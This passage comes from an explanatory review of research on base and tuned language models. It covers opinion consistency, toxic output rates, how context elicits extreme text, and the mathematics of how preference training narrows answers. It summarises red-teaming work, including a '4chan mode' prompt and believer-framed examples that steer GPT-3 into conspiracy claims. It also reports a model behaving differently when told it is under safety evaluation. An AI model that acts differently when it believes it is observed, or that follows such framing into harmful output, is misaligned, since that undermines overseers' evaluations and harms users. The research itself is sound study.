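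Option-order bias also affects claims about whose opinions a model holds. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on several large opinion surveys with around 3,800 questions. Base models seemed to agree most with whichever groups' answers were spread most evenly across the options. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models matched lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans best. Those groups' answers were the closest to an even split in that survey, so a model that answered at random would have appeared to share their opinions.

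### Related questions

Pretraining does not require a base model to hold the same position across prompts. Each prompt begins a new document, and the model is trained to match what writers of such documents tend to say. Suppose a population splits 55/45 on each of five related questions, and nearly everyone in it gives the same answer to all five. A model that matches the 55/45 split but answers each question in a separate prompt will give the same answer to all five only about 7% of the time (0.55⁵ + 0.45⁵).

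Putting the questions in one prompt should help, because the earlier answers then become evidence about who is speaking. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models fill in the whole census questionnaire this way, with a summary of the previous answers before each new question. A trained classifier still told the models' questionnaires from real ones more than 90% of the time. The classifier may have relied on how often individual answers appeared as much as on odd combinations of them, so the test does not measure incoherence alone.

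Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, measured consistency more directly, and their results seem to contradict the idea that base models are unstable. They had GPT-4 produce controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Each topic had about four questions, each with about five wordings. Including translations, there were more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. Two of the researchers read the questions in English and removed those that were vague or off topic.

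They measured four kinds of consistency:

- across paraphrases of one question
- across different questions on one topic
- between a multiple-choice answer and the position taken in a written argument
- across translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese

The measure of inconsistency uses the model's probabilities for supporting and opposing answers. It is the average distance between the distributions in a group and the single distribution closest to all of them, calculated with a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The result is zero if the probabilities never change. With two possible positions, the maximum is about 0.46, which occurs when a model goes from complete support to complete opposition.

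| Inconsistency across questions on a topic | Mean | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People (84 participants) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

These figures are for controversial American topics in English. To give an idea of the scale, a model scores about 0.12 if it moves between 67/33 and 33/67, and about 0.19 if it moves between 76/24 and 24/76. (The maximum of 0.46 matches the square root of the divergence in natural-logarithm units, and these two conversions use that form.)

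Base models were also more consistent than their tuned versions in the other families, across both topics and paraphrases, except for Llama 3 on paraphrases. The large models as a group were about as consistent as people or more so, while Moore and colleagues had expected them to be much less consistent. The tuned models were generally somewhat less consistent in written arguments than in multiple choice, except for Llama 2, which was more consistent in written arguments.

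The tuned model's inconsistency varied widely by topic. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights, while its base version scored about 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. People's inconsistency varied by topic in the same way as the tuned model's. Tuned models were also more consistent on uncontroversial subjects such as national parks.

The questions explain part of this contrast. One of the euthanasia questions asks whether it is morally acceptable, and another asks whether people could misuse it if it became legal. Plenty of people would say yes to both, which counts as one answer for and one against. The women's rights questions ask about things like equal pay for equal work, and somebody who says yes to one will probably say yes to all. A high score on euthanasia can therefore come from sensible answers, while a low score can come from ignoring what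 the questions ask, which is a plausible explanation for a base model whose score barely changes from topic to topic.

The comparison with people also makes the models look more consistent than it should, because participants could only answer yes or no, while the researchers scored models on their probabilities. A person who leans 60/40 on five questions and answers three one way and two the other gets an inconsistency score near the maximum, while a model that leans 60/40 on all five gets zero. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency for this reason.

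### Steady probabilities and changing answers

The same property of the measure largely reconciles Moore and colleagues' findings with the evidence that base models vary. They compare probability distributions rather than sampled answers so that they can distinguish a model that splits its probability evenly every time from one that puts all of it on opposite answers on different occasions. Three invented models, each answering a yes/no question in two wordings with the same meaning, show how much this choice matters.

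| Yes/no, first wording | Yes/no, second wording | Two draws disagree (same wording) | Inconsistency score | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 55/45 | 49.5% | 0 | Stays the same |
| 52/48 | 48/52 | 49.9% | 0.01 | Flips |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 2.0% | 0.44 | Flips |

The 55/45 model is perfectly consistent by Moore and colleagues' measure, yet anyone who asks it the same question twice has almost an even chance of getting two different answers. The model that goes from 99/1 to 1/99 gets nearly the worst possible score, but it repeats itself 98% of the time, so a user who always phrases the question the same way would think it had a firm opinion.

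Large base models probably resemble the 55/45 case. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these models' answers are split almost evenly between the options once the effect of option order is removed, and a model that answers every question this way can't be very inconsistent. Moore and colleagues also randomised the order of the options, and they left out most smaller models, many of which could not answer in the required format or showed an order bias. This excluded the models whose probabilities would have shifted most because of the letter A.

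Kang found something close to the 99/1 case in a small tuned model, Qwen3 4B. Kang asked it pairs of yes/no questions in both orders and recorded the probabilities at each step. For 17 of 18 pairs, the model put almost all its probability on one answer. But reversing the order of the questions completely flipped some answers, and changing which label stood for yes altered several results. This was a pilot with one model, but it shows that an answer with nearly all the probability can still change when the question is presented differently.

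Another test looks at the most likely answer instead of the probabilities. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. They asked models for their stance on each post in five ways: whether they were aligned with, favourable to, compatible with, in agreement with or supportive of it. The models could answer support, oppose, neutral or not sure, and the temperature was zero. For three model families, the researchers compared a base model with its tuned version.

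| Agreement across the five prompts | Base | Tuned | Base, without "neutral" and "not sure" | Tuned, without "neutral" and "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 54.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

Tuning increased agreement among Llama's answers to the same question and lowered it by 11 points for Gemma. Gemma's drop disappears when only answers that took a side are counted, so its tuned version mostly switched between neutrality and a position, and seldom between support and opposition. For Qwen, tuning slightly lowered agreement across all answers but raised it by 7 points among those that took a side. The tuned versions in all three families chose "neutral" much more often than the base versions, which gave them more opportunities to switch between neutrality and a position.

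These figures don't conflict with the lead in consistency that Moore and colleagues found for base models. At a temperature of zero, a shift in probabilities from 52/48 to 48/52 reverses the answer but barely changes their measure, and base models with near-even probabilities are the most prone to such reversals. The models in the three families here also have only 8 to 14 billion parameters, well below Moore and colleagues' 34 billion threshold for large models.

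Agreement between multiple-choice prompts is a poor guide to what a model will write when it has more room. Osman and colleagues also asked the tuned Gemma model to reply to posts and to comment on them, and had another model classify the stance of each text. In the 1,460 cases where at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed, the reply, the comment and the multiple-choice answer all took the same stance only 48.9% of the time. Some mismatches occurred because replies hedged or missed the post's main point, and a few because the classifying model made errors.

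## How extreme are a base model's views, and what brings them out?

A base model's average answer to political questions can be close to the centre even when many of its individual answers are extreme. In the invented example about cars, strong yes and strong no each have a probability of 15%, so they cancel in the average even though 30% of answers take a strong position. We can therefore learn little from the evidence on average positions about the tails of the output distribution, the answers far from its centre.

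### The average position

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests, ten times each, to 24 tuned models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Prompts included phrases such as "I select the answer:" to get the base models to choose an option, and GPT-3.5 matched each response to one of the allowed answers. Most of the tuned models scored left of centre. The base models scored very close to the centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from those from randomly chosen answers.

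This is weak evidence that base models have moderate views. On average, 42% of their responses matched none of the allowed answers, so the software repeated those questions up to ten times. Rozado checked a sample by hand and agreed with the automated reading on only 56% of the base models' responses, compared with 93% for the tuned models. Rozado considers the base results inconclusive.

Suppose a test has 20 questions and scores each answer from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). One model always chooses 0, while another chooses −2 or +2 with equal probability. Every answer the second model gives is as extreme as the test allows, but its average still falls within 0.4 points of zero 74% of the time, and averaging ten tests usually brings it closer. Rozado thinks the base models scored near the centre because their views on both sides cancelled out, as the second model's answers do.

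Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, got a different result with a questionnaire about how much weight people give to five moral concerns, including harm, loyalty and authority. They tested several versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and most scored closest to people who called themselves conservative. But conservatives in these surveys give the five concerns fairly equal weight, so a model that gives similar ratings whatever the question could resemble them for that reason alone. At least two of the models had also been tuned in some way. Because Abdulhai and colleagues asked each question 50 times and kept only the most common answer, their scores leave out rarer answers, including any extreme ones.

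### Rare answers and repeated draws

The best-known measurement of the tails is of toxic language. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut them in half and had language models continue the first halves. Each model continued each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

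GPT-3, then a base model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 50% of the harmless prompts. That does not mean that half of its continuations were toxic. If each answer has probability p of being toxic, and the draws are independent, then

probability of at least one toxic answer in n draws = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per answer | At least once in 25 answers | At least once in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
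| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 39.7% | 86.7% |
| 8% | 87.6% | 99.98% |

If each answer has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of getting at least one toxic answer in 25 is about 40%. Somebody who tries a prompt once will therefore probably see nothing wrong. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a company that serves a million answers will produce about a thousand toxic ones.

If every harmless prompt carries the same risk, GPT-3's published 50% corresponds to a 2.7% chance that any one answer is toxic. If the risk varies between prompts, the average must be higher. For example, if half of the prompts never led to toxic text and the other half did so 20% of the time, the model would also produce at least one toxic continuation for about 50% of prompts, but 10% of all its answers would be toxic.

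This problem disappears when there is no prompt, because every draw then comes from the same distribution. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had a 33% chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 unprompted attempts, or about 1.6% per attempt. Gehman and colleagues also scored the web pages OpenAI trained GPT-2 on and found that 4.3% were toxic. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a whole page is more likely to contain something toxic than a 20-token output, but both are a few percent or less. That is roughly what we would expect from a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text.

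Perspective API's toxicity scores are imperfect. They matched the researchers' own judgement on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's outputs, and they tend to be too high for text that mentions minority groups. The tool also measures rudeness rather than extremism, so it may score a polite argument for abolishing elections lower than swearing about a football result.

More recent base models still produce toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports a "toxicity probability" of 20% to 22% on harmless prompts and 98% to 99.5% on toxic prompts for the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The paper describes this measure as an average toxicity score, but an average cannot exceed the expected maximum score, which is about 0.85 on toxic prompts. The measure is more likely to be the share of prompts that led to toxic text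 at least once. The prompts came from a different collection, so the figures do not show whether newer base models are less toxic than GPT-3.

### How context brings out the tails

A base model can produce an extreme answer by chance, but context can make one likely. In Gehman and colleagues' test, GPT-3 produced toxic text at least once for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. Subtle cues matter too. Many of the harmless-looking prompts that led every model to write something highly toxic contained an opening quotation mark or ended in a phrase such as "full of". Perhaps the quotation mark makes a model more likely to write speech, which is often ruder than the text of an article.

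A prompt can also override information about the source of the text. The language model CTRL takes a label for the kind of text it should write. Without a prompt, it was much less toxic under its Wikipedia label than under its label for general web text. When it was given half a sentence from the web to continue, the label made little difference. It produced toxic text at least once for 44% of harmless prompts under the Wikipedia label and 50% under the web label.

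McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, showed that context can change a model's political claims. When they asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret elite, its answers were mostly neutral and factual. For example, it wrote that there was no evidence that the person behind QAnon was a military intelligence official. They then put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's viewpoint before the same questions. GPT-3 now answered that the person was a high-level government insider, and its other answers also followed the conspiracy theory. This took no further training, whereas their research centre had needed 10 to 12 hours of training on real manifestos to make GPT-2 write convincing ones.

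The mixture of sources explains how three examples can have such a large effect. Suppose that one in a thousand documents that open with a question about QAnon comes from a believer, and that each biased example is 20 times as likely to appear in a believer's document as in any other. Each example then multiplies the odds that the document comes from a believer by 20.

| Biased examples in the prompt | Probability that the source is a believer |
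|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% |
| 3 | 88.9% |

The figures are invented, and real examples are not independent evidence, but the arithmetic shows how a source that would almost never come up by chance can dominate after a few lines. The forum cues in the earlier car example worked the same way.

McGuffie and Newhouse also gave GPT-3 part of a thread from a defunct neo-Nazi forum. It continued the thread with posts by several users who held different versions of the ideology, and then wrote new threads. They took their published examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, which limits cherry-picking, but they didn't measure how often the model produced such text. Their experiments show that GPT-3 could write convincing extremist material when given extremist context, but not that it favoured those views. Its neutral answers to the plain questions suggest that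 it didn't.

Context can also make a base model more cautious. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B 20 tasks, including harmful requests. When the prompt described the task as part of an internal safety evaluation, the model refused 26% of the time and gave harmful help 26% of the time. When the prompt described it as a message from a user in a live interaction, the model refused 36% of the time and gave harmful help 20% of the time. These rates are rough because there were only 20 tasks, but they show a recent base model both refusing and helping with harmful tasks, in proportions that depend on a few words of framing.

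### Changing the pretraining data

If a base model's most extreme outputs come from its training text, changing the text should change them. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 web documents, using non-toxic documents for one version and toxic ones for another.

| Toxic text at least once in 25 attempts | Original GPT-2 | More non-toxic text | More toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
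| No prompt | 33% | 9% | 93% |
| Harmless prompts | 48% | 23% | 77% |
| Toxic prompts | 88% | 59% | 96% |

Extra training on non-toxic documents helped most when there was no prompt, reducing the implied rate of toxic output per attempt from 1.6% to 0.4%. It made the model less likely to imitate toxic sources in general, but with toxic prompts the model still wrote something toxic more than half the time.

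In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a reason to keep some toxic pages in pretraining data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus a share of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, that ranged from none to 25%. They then tried to make the models less toxic through SFT, DPO and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text as it writes, without changing its parameters.

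The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups such as ethnic and sexual minorities.

| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan text made the base model more toxic, as expected, but it also made every treatment for toxicity work better. On a sample of Gehman and colleagues' prompts, the toxicity score after DPO was 29.7 for the model trained without 4chan text and 13.0 for the model trained with it. The benefit was largest when 4chan text made up roughly 10% to 15% of the training data, and it shrank at higher proportions.

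Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to how a model represents toxicity internally. A model that has seen few toxic examples may represent toxicity with patterns of activity that it also uses for unrelated things, so suppressing toxicity damages those too. More examples should give toxicity a more distinct pattern. In support of this, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none.

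However, steering at full strength made the model with 10% 4chan text much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its next-token loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised it only to 2.65. These are also small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, so the best share of toxic text for a large model could be quite different. Still, the experiment shows that a base model with heavier tails can become a less toxic model after tuning.

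### How far tuning removes the tails

Early preference training had mixed effects on toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT and GPT-3 on Gehman and colleagues' prompts. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the two were about equally toxic without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had therefore mostly changed how well the model followed requests, whether for respectful or toxic text.

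InstructGPT also did no better than GPT-3 on stereotypes. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a sentence, for example with a different gender in each. An unbiased model would split them evenly, with an entropy of 1 bit. When asked for respectful language, InstructGPT had lower entropy, meaning a narrower distribution, which counts as more bias. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in its preferences and thought the model had become more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotypical.

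Anthropic tested its models against people who were actively trying to provoke them. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. With two replies to choose from at each turn, they had two draws instead of one. The researchers compared four types of model:

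- a plain language model, with one example conversation in its prompt
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations
- a model that drafted 16 replies and showed the two that a preference model rated least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF

The 14 examples made little difference. Larger RLHF models were harder to provoke than smaller ones, while the other three types showed no such trend. This result relies on harmlessness scores from a preference model, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on such scores. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type. Even by the preference model's scores, RLHF reduced the average harm, but some replies were still very harmful.

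Choosing from 16 drafts was the most effective defence overall, though Ganguli and colleagues say that these models often stayed harmless by being evasive. Selection works well when only a minority of drafts are harmful. If 30% are harmful and the preference model ranks them perfectly, there will almost always be two harmless drafts to show. But if the conversation has made 95% of drafts harmful, at least one of the two replies shown will be harmful 81% of the time, even with perfect ranking.

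The RLHF model was similarly susceptible to context. When the researchers asked it to enter "4chan mode", it wrote the sort of offensive text found on that site. Further training can also bring back extreme behaviour, as it did in the harmful version of GPT-4o mentioned earlier.

The effect of preference training also depends on the harm measured. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters for *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2025), using Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless replies. They applied SFT followed by either PPO or DPO and tested the models at each stage.

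| Measure | Change from the base model after SFT and PPO or DPO |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of the worst of five continuations | Negligible |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Rose from under 40% to over 80% |
| Failure to recognise wrong actions as wrong | Fell from 57% to about 39% |
| Accuracy on questions that invite false answers | Fell by a quarter |
| Leaks of private information from the conversation | Rose by 12% |

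Toxicity rose slightly during SFT and fell again during preference training, which the researchers attribute to the data. Perspective API rated 5.7% of the preferred replies as toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT teaches a model to imitate the preferred replies, including the toxic ones, while preference training with PPO or DPO uses the contrast between preferred and rejected replies.

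Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came from SFT. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that training on helpful replies makes a model more likely to agree with the user. The same tendency could explain part of the improvement in ethics, since that test described wrong actions and asked whether they were against human morality. A model that said yes more often would score worse on stereotypes and better on ethics, even if its moral judgement hadn't changed.

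Tuning reduces toxicity much more in models from large developers than in these four. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, tuning helped far more on harmless prompts than on toxic ones.

| Toxicity probability | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless prompts | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxic prompts | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, harmless prompts | 21.7% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B, toxic prompts | 99.5% | 79.3% |

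Dedicated safety data probably explains some of the difference from the 2025 experiment, which used general-purpose preferences. Different prompts also explain why recent assessments of tuned models seem to disagree. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports low toxicity for most models, with high scores in some extreme cases. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used ToxiGen prompts as a stress test and reports that 34% to 40% of replies from four tuned Llama and Qwen models were toxic.

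Burnat and Davidson compared Olmo 3 7B before and after post-training. Depending on how the prompt framed the task, the model gave harmful help in 20% to 26% of its answers before post-training and 4% to 7% after. The tuned model gave harmful help in 48 of its 840 answers, and 29 of those were responses to a single task.

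## How does preference training concentrate the distribution?

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise its average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. This objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how narrow a perfectly trained model's answers would be. RLHF and DPO share the same solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

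Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, to the power x. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

### Where the formula comes from

Adding a little probability to an answer changes the training score at a rate equal to the answer's reward minus β × ln(new probability / reference probability), apart from a constant that is the same for all answers. Moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate improves the score, but the higher rate falls as that answer's probability grows. The score stops improving when every answer has the same rate. Setting the expression equal to a constant and rearranging it gives the formula.

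*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that raising the training score is equivalent to reducing the model's KL divergence from the distribution in the formula. Training therefore moves the model towards a fixed target that depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β.

The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule in the earlier example with forum cues. The reference model provides the starting probabilities, and exp(reward/β) serves as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* takes its title from this parallel.

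To apply the formula to the question about banning cars, suppose the reward model gives a balanced answer 1 point, either strong answer 0 and off-task text −1. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are e² = 7.39 for balanced answers, 1 for strong ones and e⁻² = 0.135 for off-task text. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 2.96, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.04. Dividing each product by their total of 3.30 gives the new probabilities.

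| Kind of text | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong yes | 0 | 15% | 10.0% | 4.6% | 0.002% |
| Strong no | 0 | 15% | 10.0% | 4.6% | 0.002% |
| Balanced answer | 1 | 40% | 72.6% | 89.7% | 99.997% |
| Off-task text | −1 | 30% | 7.4% | 1.2% | under 0.000001% |
| Entropy | | 1.87 bits | 1.28 bits | 0.62 bits | 0.0006 bits |

Because of the penalty, the model still gives some strong answers at β = 0.5. If it gave only balanced answers, it would get the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 × ln(1/0.4) = 0.46, for a training score of 0.54. The distribution in the table scores higher, at 0.60, and the reference model scores 0.10.

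*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula from a different problem. Suppose a developer sets the average reward a model must reach and looks for the distribution that meets this target with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. The solution is again the reference probability times an exponential of the reward. At β = 0.5, the average reward in the car example is 0.88, and every other distribution with that average is further from the reference model.

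Reward and β appear in the formula only as a ratio, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. We therefore can't tell from β alone how strongly a training run will narrow a model's answers.

The table also treats each kind of text as a unit, but a real reward model gives slightly different scores to different wordings within a kind. Training therefore also shifts probability toward the higher-scoring wordings within each kind. If every balanced answer had exactly the same reward, their relative probabilities would not change, and the model's balanced answers would stay as varied as before.

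### From a majority to near-certainty

The rewards come from comparisons. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula shows that the reward gap between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

If 80% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln 4, or 1.39 points. Putting this into the solution cancels the logarithm against the exponential and leaves

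new odds of A over B = reference odds × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and show how strongly it favours majorities. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model and 80% of raters prefer A, the odds of A become 4¹⁰, about a million to one, so the trained model gives A 99.9999% of the time. If only 55% of raters prefer A, the trained model still gives it 88% of the time.

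| Raters preferring A | Model's probability of A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 99.996% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost exactly 100% |

When the reference model gives two answers equal probability, β affects the raters' split the way temperature affects a model's token probabilities. A β of 1 reproduces the split, and smaller values sharpen it by raising the odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which gives a power between 10 and 100. InstructGPT's value of 0.02 gives a power of 50.

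The reference model can offset this only if it gives the minority answer a much higher probability. For the two answers to end up equally likely after an 80/20 vote at β = 0.1, the reference model would have to make the minority answer about a million times as likely as the majority answer.

The result also holds for more than two answers if the raters' choices fit a generalised Bradley–Terry model, with each answer's share being the proportion of people who like it best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the model would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

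Whether this sharpening is a fault depends on why raters disagree. An 80/20 split can mean that a fifth of people hold a different view, or that everyone prefers A but clicks on B a fifth of the time by mistake. Both produce the same reward gap. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in Anthropic's public preference data, and say that much of this is thought to be noise. Sharpening the split works like a majority vote, which removes errors when the disagreement is noise but removes the minority's view when people hold different views.

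They also suggest that a model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if raters hardly cared which. That happens only if β is small or the preference is noticeable. If raters prefer one word 51% of the time, the model uses it 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 88% of the time at β = 0.02. If raters are exactly tied, the formula keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the two words.

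These calculations assume that the reward model has learned the true split. Most comparisons in InstructGPT's data had only one label, so the observed split for each of those pairs was 100/0, and the logarithm of those odds is infinite. A reward model can recover something like 80/20 only by generalising across many similar pairs. DPO faces the same problem more directly because it has no separate reward model. It rearranges the solution to express the reward as β × ln(new probability / reference probability), plus a constant that cancels in comparisons, and fits this expression to the raters' choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this implied reward is unreliable for answers that are very unlikely under the reference model.

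### Ties, near-ties and the strength of the penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues trace narrowing to the target itself. Even with unlimited computing power and perfect training, they argue, the usual settings ask for a distribution concentrated on very few answers. Their analysis compares any two answers:

ln(new odds) = ln(reference odds) + (reward gap) / β

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 points higher. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. At β = 0.02, which InstructGPT used, it becomes 148 times as likely. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means raters would prefer that answer only 52.5% of the time.

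When two answers earn equal rewards, training preserves their odds under the reference model, whatever the value of β. This matters for training with verifiable rewards, where every correct solution usually earns the same reward. If the reference model uses one correct method of solving a problem 15 times as often as another, the ideal trained model does too. A weaker penalty makes wrong solutions rarer but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct methods.

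Between these cases, β determines whether the model favours a familiar answer or a slightly better one. GX-Chen and colleagues work through an example in which the familiar answer has a reward of 0.75, the better one has a reward of 1, and the reference model makes the familiar one 6.7 times as likely. The two are equally likely at β = 0.132. At 0.15 the familiar answer is still about 1.3 times as likely as the better one, while at 0.1 the better one is 1.8 times as likely. At 0.01 the better answer is about ten billion times as likely. However large β is, the familiar answer is never more than 6.7 times as likely, so the model keeps giving both answers regularly unless β is small.

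GX-Chen and colleagues show that narrowing can occur with either direction of the KL divergence, although researchers often blame the usual one. The usual penalty averages over the current model's own answers, so it only slightly penalizes abandoning an answer the reference model used to give. Averaging over the reference model's answers penalizes this much more, and many people expect it to preserve variety. It has a different solution, but that solution can also be highly concentrated. In the car example at β = 0.1, it would give balanced answers 95.7% of the time, each strong answer 1.4% and off-task text 1.5%. The share of balanced answers is far less extreme than 99.997%, but still far above the original 40%.

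They tested their account by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and several random starts, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured.

They then changed the rewards, taking one good answer that is likely under the reference model and giving rarer good answers just enough extra reward to make them equally probable in the target. Many runs now produced 1 and 2 about equally often, which supports the claim that the target matters. But the target doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs. Those runs rewarded 1 and 2 equally, so matching the target should have preserved the starting odds between them, not led any run to settle on 2.

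### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far, ties have been harmless: if raters like two answers equally, the target keeps their reference odds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that real raters break such ties in favour of familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily read statements to be truer. They call the resulting tendency typicality bias and write the reward as

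reward = true quality + α × ln(reference probability)

plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The reference probability stands in for how typical a text is, and the weight α measures how much raters care about this. Substituting the reward into the solution gives

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Among answers of equal quality, the reference distribution is now raised to a power greater than one, as it would be when sampling at a low temperature. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the power is 7. If the reference model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, their odds become 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, so the trained model gives them about 94% and 6% of the time.

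*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer people had rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality between it and the other answer went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. A fit to all 28,283 pairs, with correctness as a separate factor, gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

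In another test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one between 52% and 62% of the time in four preference datasets. GPT-4 had supplied the ratings in one of those datasets, so the pattern is not limited to human ratings.

These estimates can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens. The two agree for a one-token answer. For a 200-token answer, the matching weight is 0.6/200, or 0.003, and the power at β = 0.1 is 1.03 instead of 7, so a 60/40 split would barely change. The measured bias is large enough to collapse the choice of a single word, but it isn't evidence that whole essays collapse as the formula suggests.

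The ratings may reflect quality as well as familiarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, so a test of whether people prefer typical text has to hold quality fixed. Two equally correct answers may still differ in clarity or completeness. If raters marked some unlikely answers down because they were badly written, the estimate of α would include that penalty as bias towards the familiar.

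### How an early lead grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training as well as its destination. Reinforcement learning updates a model using answers it has just written. It therefore tries common answers more often than rare ones, and reinforces them more often too. In their idealised model, with no penalty,

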